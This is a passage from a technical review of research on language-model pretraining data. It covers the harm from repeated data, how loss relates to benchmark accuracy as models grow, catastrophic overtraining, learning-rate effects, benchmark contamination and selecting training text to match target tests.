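Even a corpus that is mostly new can contain a small set of documents that recur many times. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, measured how much this repetition harms a model. In the team's runs, 90 percent of the training tokens were new and 10 percent came from a small pool that the model read repeatedly. They varied the size of the pool while keeping its share of the tokens constant.

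The damage was greatest for pools of intermediate size. A large pool repeated a few times is close to new text, and a model can memorise a tiny pool without losing much else. An intermediate pool is too large to memorise that easily but repeats often enough to distort what the model learns. The researchers found the same pattern in a simple linear regression, so it isn't specific to language models.

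The most harmful pool of repeated text was much larger for larger models. For a model with 34 million parameters, it had about 50,000 tokens, repeated 1,400 times. For one with 344 million, it had 4.5 million tokens, repeated 155 times. The small model's run would repeat a pool of 4.5 million tokens only about 15 times, far from the worst case, so a developer who tested that pool on the small model would see little reason to replace it with new text.

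At their worst, the repeats raised the loss by 1 to 4 percent. Chudnovsky and colleagues converted such increases into compute by estimating how much training a model would need to reach the same loss without repeats. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the worst pool wasted 19 percent of the compute at 34 million parameters and 33 percent at 344 million. On their fitted curve, the 33 percent corresponds to a rise in loss from about 2.93 to 3.01. They conclude that loss alone understates the practical effect of repeats because loss falls slowly as compute increases, which is also why data prices are so sensitive. They fitted the curve to only six runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

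### How often each kind of text can repeat

The value of new text also depends on its subject. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed one specialised collection at a time with new web pages and repeated it up to seven times. They kept the total number of training tokens per parameter constant, at more than 100. Loss on held-out text of the same kind was lowest after these numbers of passes:

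| Kind of text | Passes at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medical text | 3 to 4 |

The best number of passes rose slightly with model size, which supports the view that proportional tests are safe. The best number hardly depended on how much unique text of that kind the researchers had.

These figures don't show that a fifth pass over mathematics is as good as new mathematics, because the extra passes in this experiment replaced web pages. When Li and colleagues instead kept the share of specialised text constant and replaced unique documents with repeats, more unique text always gave a lower loss. The difference between one pass and four was small for mathematics, but for Wikipedia the loss rose sharply after two passes. A developer who already has some of each may therefore gain more from new encyclopedia-like text than from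 the same amount of new mathematics.

Li and colleagues found that the kinds of text with the lowest loss could be repeated the most times. Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite. Of their seven sources, code was the most predictable, but models trained on it got worse soonest with repetition, while those trained on books held up best. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Chai and Xiong trained each model on a single source, repeated in full, while Li and colleagues mixed the repeated text with new web pages and used dropout. Neither ranking is safe to apply to another training recipe without testing it.

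The effect of repetition also depends on the learning-rate schedule. In Li and colleagues' runs, the loss began to rise after fewer passes through the data when the learning rate started to fall early in training. A pilot run with a constant learning rate could therefore understate the harm from repetition in a final run that lowers the rate.

The benefit of new mathematics text appeared only in the loss on mathematics. When Li and colleagues replaced unique mathematics with repeated mathematics, the loss on scientific papers and news hardly changed at any model size.

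## Does the gap between loss and benchmarks widen as models grow?

If the gap means the accuracy gained for a given drop in loss, it widens on hard tests and narrows on easy ones as models grow. The shape of the loss-to-accuracy curve is enough to explain this, without any residual gain. Larger models also learn rarer facts and skills, but their loss is lower too, so it may already reflect the difference. The clearest case of a residual gain that grew with model size comes from *SMELT* (2026), which changed the models' design rather than their data.

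### Doubling the data for a small and a large model

Suppose a developer doubles the training text from 100 to 200 billion tokens, all of it new, for a model with 1 billion parameters and another with 100 billion. Under the additive scaling law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the loss falls by 0.044 in both. To convert loss L into accuracy, we can use the exponential curve from Gadre and colleagues, written for accuracy instead of error:

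accuracy = 1 − ε + k × exp(−γL).

We assume round values of 0.85 for ε, 2 for k and 0.75 for γ, which give plausible average scores on a mixed set of tests. To get a steeper curve, we also model a test with five-token answers. We assume that the loss on each answer token equals the model's excess loss on general text, so accuracy is exp(−5 × excess loss). The results are illustrations, not forecasts for real models.

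| Measure | 1 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.372 to 2.328 | 2.087 to 2.042 |
| Average score (%) | 48.8 to 49.9 | 56.8 to 58.2 |
| Five-token answers (%) | 6.2 to 7.8 | 26.0 to 32.4 |

The larger model gains more accuracy from the same drop in loss. On the average score the difference is small, 1.4 points against 1.1. On five-token answers it is 6.4 points against 1.5. The ratio of the large model's gain to the small one's is

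exp(γ × (A/N₁^a − A/N₂^a)),

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the small and large models, and γ is 5 for the five-token test. The expression in the inner brackets is the difference between the two models' losses when they train on the same data, here 0.285. It can't exceed 0.357, which is the part of the small model's loss that comes from its size. So even an infinitely large model would gain only 1.5 points on the average score. How far the gap widens therefore depends mainly on the steepness of the test.

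The calculation puts both models on the same curve, so neither has a residual gain. The additive law may also exaggerate the mismatch between loss and accuracy, since the larger model's loss would fall somewhat more under Videau and colleagues' coupled law.

### When the data grows with the model

Developers usually train larger models on more text. The next table uses the same law and the same two curves to show the effect of doubling each model's data from 20 tokens per parameter.

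| Parameters | Drop in loss | Average score: gain in points | Gain per 0.01 of loss | Five-token answers: gain in points | Gain per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.080 | 1.8 | 0.23 | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| 10 billion | 0.034 | 1.1 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 1.14 |
| 100 billion | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.8 | 2.60 |
| 1 trillion | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 2.4 | 3.75 |

With each increase in model size, the same reduction in loss adds more accuracy. This gain approaches a limit because the loss can't fall below its irreducible part. At that limit, reducing the loss by 0.01 adds 0.38 points to the average score and 5 points on five-token answers.

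The gain from each doubling shrinks from the start on the average score. On five-token answers, it grows until the models have somewhere between 10 and 100 billion parameters, and then it shrinks. A developer who divides accuracy by loss would therefore see loss understating the data's value more and more, while another who counts points per doubling in the same runs would eventually see the data becoming less valuable.

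Points per doubling are more useful for deciding what to buy, but they still overstate the value of extra data for the larger model, because doubling its data takes 100 times as many tokens. The model with 1 billion parameters gains 1.8 points on the average score from 20 billion more tokens, while the one with 100 billion parameters gains 0.5 points from 2 trillion more.

### Hard tests and easy tests

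On an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the ceiling, the larger model can gain either more or less than the smaller one, depending on the test. The table covers the same doubling from 100 to 200 billion tokens for two tests. Both use the earlier curve for a four-option test, which runs from 25 to 95 percent, and they differ only in the loss at the midpoint, which is 2.0 for the hard test and 2.4 for the easy one.

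| Test | 1 billion parameters: accuracy (%) | Gain in points | 100 billion parameters: accuracy (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 26.7 to 27.5 | 0.9 | 45.7 to 52.7 | 7.0 |
| Easy | 64.9 to 72.1 | 7.2 | 92.1 to 93.1 | 1.0 |

All four gains come from the same 0.044 drop in loss. On the hard test, the data looks nearly eight times as valuable for the large model as for the small one, but on the easy test it looks about seven times as valuable for the small model. Loss and benchmarks can therefore diverge with scale on this year's hard benchmarks and stop diverging on the same benchmarks a few years later, once models score near the maximum.

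Fogelson and colleagues prove a related result about competition between developers. Suppose two developers' effective training compute grows exponentially, but one's grows faster. On any score with an upper limit, the difference between their models eventually disappears, provided that more compute never lowers the score. But on log(1/error rate), which has no upper limit, the difference keeps growing.

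That choice of measure also affects the value of data. When errors are rare on the five-token test, the error rate is roughly five times the excess loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, doubling the data removes about 11 percent of the excess loss at every size in the table, and so about 11 percent of the remaining mistakes. If every model instead starts with 100 billion tokens, doubling the data removes 8 percent of the excess loss at 1 billion parameters and 16 percent at 100 billion. A user who cares about the number of mistakes may therefore value the extra data just as much when accuracy is near its ceiling, even though the gain in points is smaller.

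### Skills that only larger models learn

The calculations assume that models with the same loss have the same abilities. But a large model might learn different things from the added text than a small one would. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small model cannot learn some parts of the training text, however long it trains.

Their argument starts from the additive scaling law. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a 1-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 2.174 with unlimited data, while a 10-billion-parameter model reaches 2.131 with only 200 billion tokens. So the larger model must be learning something that the smaller one can't learn from more text.

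To find out what that is, Huang and colleagues studied simple networks that learn 32 regression tasks at once. Each task depends on several features, and a network has room for only so many. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is

utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters to the task.

Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare task makes up the other 5 percent. In each task, the features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the common task's first four, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

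Doubling the amount of data doesn't help the smaller network in this example, because the rare task still makes up 5 percent of the data. Raising that share to 12 percent would help, because the rare task's best feature would then rank third. A developer with a small model can therefore gain more from a batch of text on a neglected subject than from a much larger batch of the usual mixture.

Small networks also tend to forget. Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a while and then supplied the missed examples all at once, keeping the total the same. Narrow networks briefly learned the task after each batch, then lost it while training on common tasks. Wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it with the next batch.

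The researchers then tested these ideas on language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two invented tasks: comparing symbols according to a hidden order, and modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The frequency of these tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than small ones did. Only larger models that frequently saw modular addition learned a rule for it that worked on new examples.

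Measurements inside the models supported the explanation. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped by chance with the direction needed to learn the comparison task. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the updates had almost no overlap with that direction, so ordinary text did little to overwrite what the model had learned about the task.

This is good evidence that the same added text can teach a large model something that a small one misses, but it isn't evidence of a residual gain. The larger models presumably also had lower losses on ordinary text, and Huang and colleagues did not match models by loss. They also caution that they did not test very large or overtrained models.

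### Factual knowledge and model size

Real facts show a similar pattern. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted how often facts appeared in a training corpus and tested models of different sizes and designs that had all trained on it. Most models scored about the same on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones.

*Neurograf v1* (2026) shows that a high ratio of training tokens to parameters can do little for a small model. Its five Romanian language models, with 160 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the same 131 billion tokens. On the WWTBM quiz benchmark, accuracy rose by about 19.6 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The largest model scored 65.0 percent with only 22 tokens per parameter, while the smallest scored far lower with 791 tokens per parameter.

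After an early phase of rapid learning, further training also improved each model's quiz score much less than moving to a larger model did. A developer who tested the last few tens of billions of tokens on the smallest model might conclude that they contained little useful knowledge. But comparing models of different sizes trained on the same text doesn't measure how much the extra text helped the largest model. It also doesn't show that loss would have understated that benefit, since larger models trained on the same text normally have lower losses.

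In at least one case, much of the effect of model size disappears when models are compared at equal loss. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tracks when Pythia models learn each of 300 facts, using nine training runs for each size. At equal held-out loss, the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters had learned almost the same number of facts, with a median difference of 2.1. This agrees with the studies in which models of all sizes fell on one loss-to-accuracy curve, though both models are tiny and differ in size by just over a factor of two.

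*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared the losses of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, trained on ten sources or selections of text. The larger models used 175 times as much compute. Text that gave the small models a low loss usually did the same for the large ones. The small models' losses explained 99 percent of the variation in the large models' losses on C4 and HellaSwag, but only 65 percent on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

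With an even smaller model, of 40 million parameters, the agreement was weaker on both SQuAD and the factual questions in TriviaQA. So small models can be good enough for choosing between sources but still be poor guides to particular skills. A high correlation doesn't mean that good text helps both sizes equally. If switching sources lowered the loss by 0.1 in every small model and 0.2 in every large one, the correlation would still be perfect. Khaddaj and colleagues also changed the source of the text rather than its amount.

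### Withholding the examples of one skill

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, ran an experiment closer to the one the claim requires. They varied the amount of training on one skill at several model sizes and compared the models at equal loss on everything else.

Marosi and Antal's main example is chess, where the models read games as text and the skill is getting the king out of check. They left every move in the text but trained some models to predict only a fraction of the replies to check. They then measured how much probability each model gave to legal escapes relative to moves that left the king in check.

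Keeping only 10 percent of those examples delayed the skill. To reach a given level of competence, a model needed a loss on other positions 0.29 to 0.49 lower than a model trained on all the examples. Between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters, this difference changed by at most 0.03 for each tenfold increase in size, so at equal loss, the missing examples held back large and small models by about the same amount.

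But the cost rose as the loss fell. For a given chess position, Marosi and Antal's formula is

odds after thinning = odds with full training × (f + τ)/(1 + τ).

Here f is the fraction of examples kept, and τ measures how much the rest of the training data teaches about the skill. Because τ is expressed relative to what the skill's own examples teach, it shrinks as the model improves, from about 0.15 at a loss of 2.8 to 0.014 at 1.85. Suppose a fully trained model gives legal escapes a probability of 90 percent at a certain position. The formula gives these results for models with fewer examples:

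| Examples kept | Probability of a legal escape at a loss of 2.8 (%) | Probability at a loss of 1.85 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 78 | 74 |
| None | 54 | 11 |

A larger model usually reaches a lower loss, so it goes further into the range where missing examples hurt most. The benefit that general loss misses can therefore grow as models improve, at least for text that teaches a skill the rest of the corpus covers poorly. This growth comes from the lower loss rather than the number of parameters.

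As models grow, they also need less data to learn a missing skill. When Marosi and Antal gave chess models the examples withheld from their earlier training, the models needed less than 1 percent of the tokens a new model would have needed to reach the same level, or up to 7.5 percent counting the steps used to restart training. In chess and web text, the number of tokens needed fell about tenfold for each unit by which a fully trained model's log odds exceeded the target level. A small batch of the right text can therefore help a strong model a great deal, even though its effect on average loss may be too small to notice.

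The formula worked well for check in chess and for naming the capitals of countries in web-text models with 7 billion parameters, but it was far off on a bracket-matching task. The loss that Marosi and Antal used to match models also excludes the positions where they withheld training, so it couldn't have reflected most of the benefit. The experiment is therefore a good model of rare skills but a poor one of general web text, where extra data improves everything a little. The amount of unique text also stayed the same throughout.

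### A residual gain that grew with model size

*SMELT*, a study by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other organisations, measured residual gains directly at several model sizes. It compared two versions of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The ordinary version runs each layer once, while the looped version runs the middle half of its layers twice. The researchers adjusted the looped models so that both versions had nearly the same compute per token, total parameters and memory use, and trained them on the same text.

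They trained 16 models of each version, one for each combination of four sizes and four levels of sparsity (how much of the model each token leaves unused). They evaluated each model at six points in training, which gave 96 results per version. Then, using only the ordinary models, they fitted S-shaped curves to predict each of three measures from validation loss, and checked whether the looped models did better than predicted.

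On average they did, at every size. The three measures are the loss on correct written answers, the score on DCLM Core (a set of 22 tasks), and the score on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge).

| Parameters used per token | Answer loss below prediction | DCLM Core above prediction (points) | MMLU above prediction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.0017 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 200 million | 0.0065 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
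| 600 million | 0.0116 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.0123 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The residual gain grew steadily with model size on the first two measures. On MMLU, it was larger for the two bigger models than for the two smaller ones, but it fell slightly from the second-largest model to the largest.

The evidence that the gap widens is weaker than it might seem from 96 results, which come from only 16 runs, each evaluated six times. The researchers trained each configuration only once. In an earlier comparison of looped designs, the design with the lowest loss (1.8517) scored 29.7 on DCLM Core, while another with a loss of 1.8544 scored 31.8. Differences of this size between single runs could account for much of the growth from 0.5 to 1.2 points, although averaging over several runs reduces the noise.

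A residual gain can also grow in points even when the underlying advantage stays the same. Suppose a looped model always performs like an ordinary model whose loss is 0.01 lower than its own. On the S-shaped curves used for the hard and easy tests, that advantage adds 0.3 points when the loss is 0.3 above the midpoint, and nearly 1.8 points at the midpoint. MMLU is especially susceptible to this problem, because the ordinary model scored at least 10 points above chance in only 30 of the 96 comparisons. The answer-loss result is harder to explain this way, because answer loss has no guessing floor and the fitted curve accounts for 99.7 percent of its variation among the ordinary models.

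The growth varied by skill. On symbolic problems, the residual gain rose from 0.3 points at the smallest model size to 1.9 at the largest. On world knowledge it fell from 0.7 to 0.1, and on reading comprehension from 4.7 to 1.3. If extra data worked mainly by teaching rare facts, its residual gains might follow a different pattern.

*SMELT* also suggests why average loss understated the benefit. The looped models improved most on long documents and gained more from examples in the prompt than the ordinary models did. Average loss mixes these improvements with many predictions that need little context. New training text could have a similar effect if it helped models learn to use long contexts, but *SMELT* doesn't test that, since both kinds of model trained on the same text.

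### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies varies the amount of unique text at several model sizes and then reports how the residual gain changes. An experiment to test the claim could have four steps:

1. Train models of at least three sizes on several amounts of text from the same mixture, without repeating any, and train each combination more than once.
2. For each size, fit the loss-to-accuracy curve to models of the other sizes.
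3. Calculate each model's residual gain, and find how much it changes when the data doubles.
4. Compare that change across sizes.

If doubling the data leaves the residual unchanged at every model size, the curve fully accounts for the effect of the extra data. If the residual rises by the same amount at every size, loss understates the value of the extra data, but the gap doesn't widen with scale. Only a rise that grows with model size would support the claim that the gap widens. The researchers should check the result on answer probabilities as well as accuracy, because a change in accuracy alone could come from the slope of the curve.

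Some of the models should have equal losses, so that the result doesn't depend entirely on the fitted curve. Under the additive law, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on about 450 billion tokens has the same loss, 2.175, as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Training the smaller model would take only about a third more compute than training the larger one. A model with 1 billion parameters could match that loss only with practically unlimited text.

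Researchers could run a first version of this test on existing models. *SMELT* trained ordinary models at four sizes on roughly 20 to 215 billion tokens without repeats. A single curve explained 97.4 percent of the variation in their DCLM Core scores and 91.1 percent in their MMLU scores, which leaves limited room for a large gain from data beyond what the curve predicts. The test would break down the remaining variation by model size and amount of training text.

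The 104 models from Gadre and colleagues also cover many combinations of size and data. The team's forecast of average benchmark error was nearly exact for the largest model trained on RedPajama, but had a relative error of 3.6 percent for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. Part of that miss might be because overtraining helped or hurt benchmark performance in ways the loss doesn't capture, but checking this would require repeating the calculation with the measured loss.

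## When does loss overstate the value of extra data, or a benchmark exaggerate it?

Loss overstates the value of extra data when a model gets better at predicting text but no better, or worse, at its intended task. This has happened when the pretraining text was a poor match for the task, and when very long pretraining left a model easily damaged by fine-tuning. Benchmarks can also exaggerate the value of extra data if the added text contains the test questions or closely resembles them.

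### Better loss, worse translations

An early example comes from machine translation. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on a mixture of English and one of the others. Pretraining never repeated text, so later checkpoints had trained on more unique data. They fine-tuned checkpoints from each run to translate from English into another language, then measured the loss on held-out translations and the BLEU score, which is based on how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a model's translation also appear in a reference translation.

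When the pretraining text was half English and half French, loss and BLEU both improved steadily on English-to-French translation. When the text was all English and the fine-tuning set had 42 or 210 million tokens of translations, loss kept falling, but BLEU stopped improving steadily and sometimes fell. When the fine-tuning set had 21 billion tokens, the amount of pretraining hardly mattered.

Isik and colleagues measured how well the pretraining text matched the task with an alignment score:

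alignment = P₁ × P₂ + 0.7 × P₁ + 0.8 × P₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the pretraining text in the source and target languages. For English to French, the even mixture scores 1, French alone 0.8, English alone 0.7, and German or Romanian alone zero. BLEU became erratic with English, German or Romanian alone, but not with French alone. So the two outcomes depended on whether the pretraining text included French, the language the model had to write. But a poor match doesn't always cause trouble. On English to German, BLEU improved steadily even after pretraining on French or Romanian alone.

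The loss was already measured on translations after fine-tuning, so better held-out text would not have solved this problem. The mismatch may arise because loss scores each token given the correct words before it, while BLEU scores a translation the model generates from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. Isik and colleagues did not establish the cause, though they ruled out BLEU's penalty for short translations.

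They recommend fine-tuning several checkpoints and fitting the translation score to

score = (log(A × D^α))^β,

where D is the amount of pretraining data and the other symbols are constants. If the scores don't follow such a curve, more of the same text is unlikely to help.

### Molecules written as text

In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) found a similar problem in chemistry. They trained models to fill in missing symbols in molecules written as strings of text, then tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's biological activity or quantum properties.

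Pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters, more data or longer training, and larger models also tended to do better on downstream tasks. But for a model with 4.9 million parameters, increasing the data from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens usually improved task performance, while a further increase to 5.3 billion helped little and made some results worse. A developer who used loss to choose between more data and a larger model would have used too much data.

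In the longest run of that model, on 42.4 billion tokens, task performance peaked before the end of the first epoch, so repeated data can't have caused the decline that followed. After the peak, fine-tuned performance levelled off, and performance with a linear probe, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged, tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower loss went with worse linear-probe results.

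The loss on the molecules used in the tasks fell too, so choosing better held-out text would not have revealed the problem here either. Flatness had predicted downstream performance in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, but it did not reveal the problem in the chemical model, which kept getting flatter as its linear-probe results declined.

This is an extreme case of overtraining. One epoch gave the model about 8,700 tokens per parameter, and a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 61 trillion tokens to match that ratio. Strings of atoms also have far less variety than human language, so extra data may stop helping at a very different point for ordinary text.

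### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

Ordinary language models can show the same reversal. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model improved on every benchmark as it trained on more text. But after instruction fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 percent worse on the ARC science questions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint performed about as well as one trained on half as much text.

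In this case, the base model's benchmark scores were as misleading as its loss. Springer and colleagues call the effect catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their parameters. They trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added the same amount of random noise to each one's parameters. The more text a model had trained on, the more the noise hurt its predictions. The same was true of fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate.

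Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for the damage:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (size of the parameter change)² × curvature.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends in the direction that fine-tuning moves the parameters. Suppose fine-tuning a model raises its loss on general text by 0.10. Doubling the pretraining data lowers the loss by 0.044 before fine-tuning, but if it also raises the curvature by half, the same parameter change now adds 0.15. After fine-tuning, the loss of the model pretrained on twice the data is 0.006 higher than the original model's.

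Springer and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a simple linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². Adding noise with variance γ² to each weight then distorts the new pattern too, which raises the loss by about 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs. Learning a pattern weaker than 2dγ² therefore increases the loss after noise is added, and the network learns these weak patterns last.

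A lower learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage, but the model may learn less of the new task. Springer and colleagues chose the rate that gave each checkpoint its best results on the fine-tuning task, and still found declines.

They did not find the effect in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model's decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while the larger model was trained on at most about 430 per parameter. If the decline begins at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the larger model would need over 17 trillion tokens to reach it, but nobody has established that the ratio is fixed.

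### Is the extra data to blame?

Later work suggests that the learning-rate schedule causes much of the problem. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining to reduce the loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, whose developers had kept the rate constant for most of the run. The models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that period and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In the smaller model, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

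Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, not the number of tokens alone, drives the effect, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and those trained on more text were still more sensitive. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the schedule could still explain part of that difference.

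Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea by never lowering the learning rate. The table compares their results for these models with the best result on each measure from models trained with a falling rate.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Average score before fine-tuning (points) | Average score after fine-tuning (points) |
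|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

In every comparison, the constant rate gave worse results before fine-tuning and better results after it. At 8 billion parameters, its loss was higher by nearly three times the 0.044 reduction from doubling the data in the Chinchilla example, yet the fine-tuned model scored higher. The gains are small, and 0.3 points could be noise, but a developer who chose between these models by loss would have picked the one that scored lower after fine-tuning each time.

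Watts and colleagues trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens, using either ordinary training or a method that favours flat solutions, and then fine-tuned them on code. When both had learned the code equally well, loss on web text had risen by about 0.5 in the ordinary model but only 0.1 in the flatter one. With further pretraining, the ordinary models eventually became more fragile while the flatter ones kept improving, so extra data doesn't have to make a model harder to fine-tune.

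The method roughly doubles the computation in each training step, but developers can wait until the end of training to use it. Watts and colleagues applied it to a 1-billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training. This reduced the harm from later fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 percent.

### Only 39 percent of tasks followed a simple trend

These failures come from particular kinds of training. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* reanalyses the models trained by Gadre and colleagues to measure how often accuracy follows loss in a simple way across 46 tasks. Accuracy was close to linear in a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, on only 18 of the tasks (39 percent).

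That doesn't mean loss overstated the value of data on the other 28. Those tasks fall into five groups:

- **Inverse:** accuracy fell as the loss improved.
- **Nonmonotonic:** accuracy changed direction along the way.
- **Noisy:** accuracy improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** accuracy showed no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** accuracy stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

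Only the inverse tasks and parts of the nonmonotonic ones clearly show loss overstating progress. On breakthrough tasks, a small improvement in loss can come just before a large gain in accuracy. The 39 percent figure is also compatible with the accurate forecasts by Gadre and colleagues, because they predicted an average over selected tasks.

Changing the validation set can reverse a comparison, as it did for the models trained on C4 and RedPajama. Other parts of the experimental setup can change the trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* compares ten tasks that appear both in that work and in *DataDecide*. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean curve in the other. The two projects used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the *DataDecide* models showed no trend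 because their losses covered too narrow a range. If accuracy rises by 10 points for each unit drop in loss, two models whose losses differ by 0.1 should be only 1 point apart, and noise can easily put the worse model ahead.

### Leaked test questions

When accuracy rises more than loss predicts, the benchmark may be exaggerating the value of the extra data. Suppose a training set of 100 billion tokens includes a leaked test of 1,000 questions, each 100 tokens long. The test makes up one token in a million, so learning it has almost no effect on the loss on other text, but it could raise the benchmark score by many points, which would look exactly like a residual gain.

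Leaked benchmark data can also make the gap between loss and accuracy seem to widen with scale. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added benchmark data to pretraining text. In one, the leaked examples raised scores more for larger models and for models that saw the examples more often. In another, leaked translations inflated the BLEU score of an 8-billion-parameter model more than that of a 1-billion-parameter model.

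Text that leaks benchmark answers could also look more valuable when added near the end of training than when added earlier. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that added the answers to questions from seven benchmarks early in training. Their effect grew with the number of repetitions and faded as the model trained on other text, though it was still detectable for answers repeated 144 times.

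*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some models wrote out other test questions in full, including the options and answers. The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked question as wrong. For example, if a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, including all 50 that leaked, its score falls from 70 to 65 percent. This correction is harsh, because the model might have answered some of the 50 correctly without having seen them. It scored 68.4 percent on the other 950 questions.

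Searching the training data for exact copies misses reworded test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned models on such rewordings. Scores rose even on questions from the same benchmark that the models had not seen in any form, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, rewordings could raise these scores as much as exact copies did. Training on items that covered similar subjects but were not rewordings had no such effect. The same text may have a weaker effect in a large pretraining mix than in these fine-tuning experiments.

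### Choosing text to match the test

Text can also favour a benchmark without containing any of its questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, tests how far developers can raise scores by choosing such text. Its method has three steps:

1. An embedding model compares a sample of 10 million web documents with examples from the benchmarks' training sets.
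2. Each document gets a score based on how highly it ranks for the benchmark example it matches best.
3. A simple classifier learns to predict which documents score highly, then picks out the top 10 percent of the whole collection, measured in tokens.

The researchers first targeted one benchmark at a time, using models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. These are some of the scores, in percent:

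| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten tests | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The TriviaQA score more than triples between the first row and the third, though all the models were the same size and trained on the same number of tokens. Judging by HellaSwag alone, the text chosen for HellaSwag would seem the best of the four, but the model trained on it scored close to chance on MMLU.

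Targeting all ten tests at once avoids the worst of these trade-offs, but not all. In longer training runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, the researchers also tested the models on 39 other benchmarks. DCLM-Baseline is an existing method for choosing good web text.

| How the researchers chose the text | Average of the ten tests (%) | Average of the other 39 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
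| Targeted the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Targeted the other 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Training on text targeted at the ten tests raised scores on those tests by 1.7 points over DCLM-Baseline, but lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1 points. The researchers estimate that targeting made training 1.8 times as compute-efficient as DCLM-Baseline, but that figure comes from the ten targeted tests.

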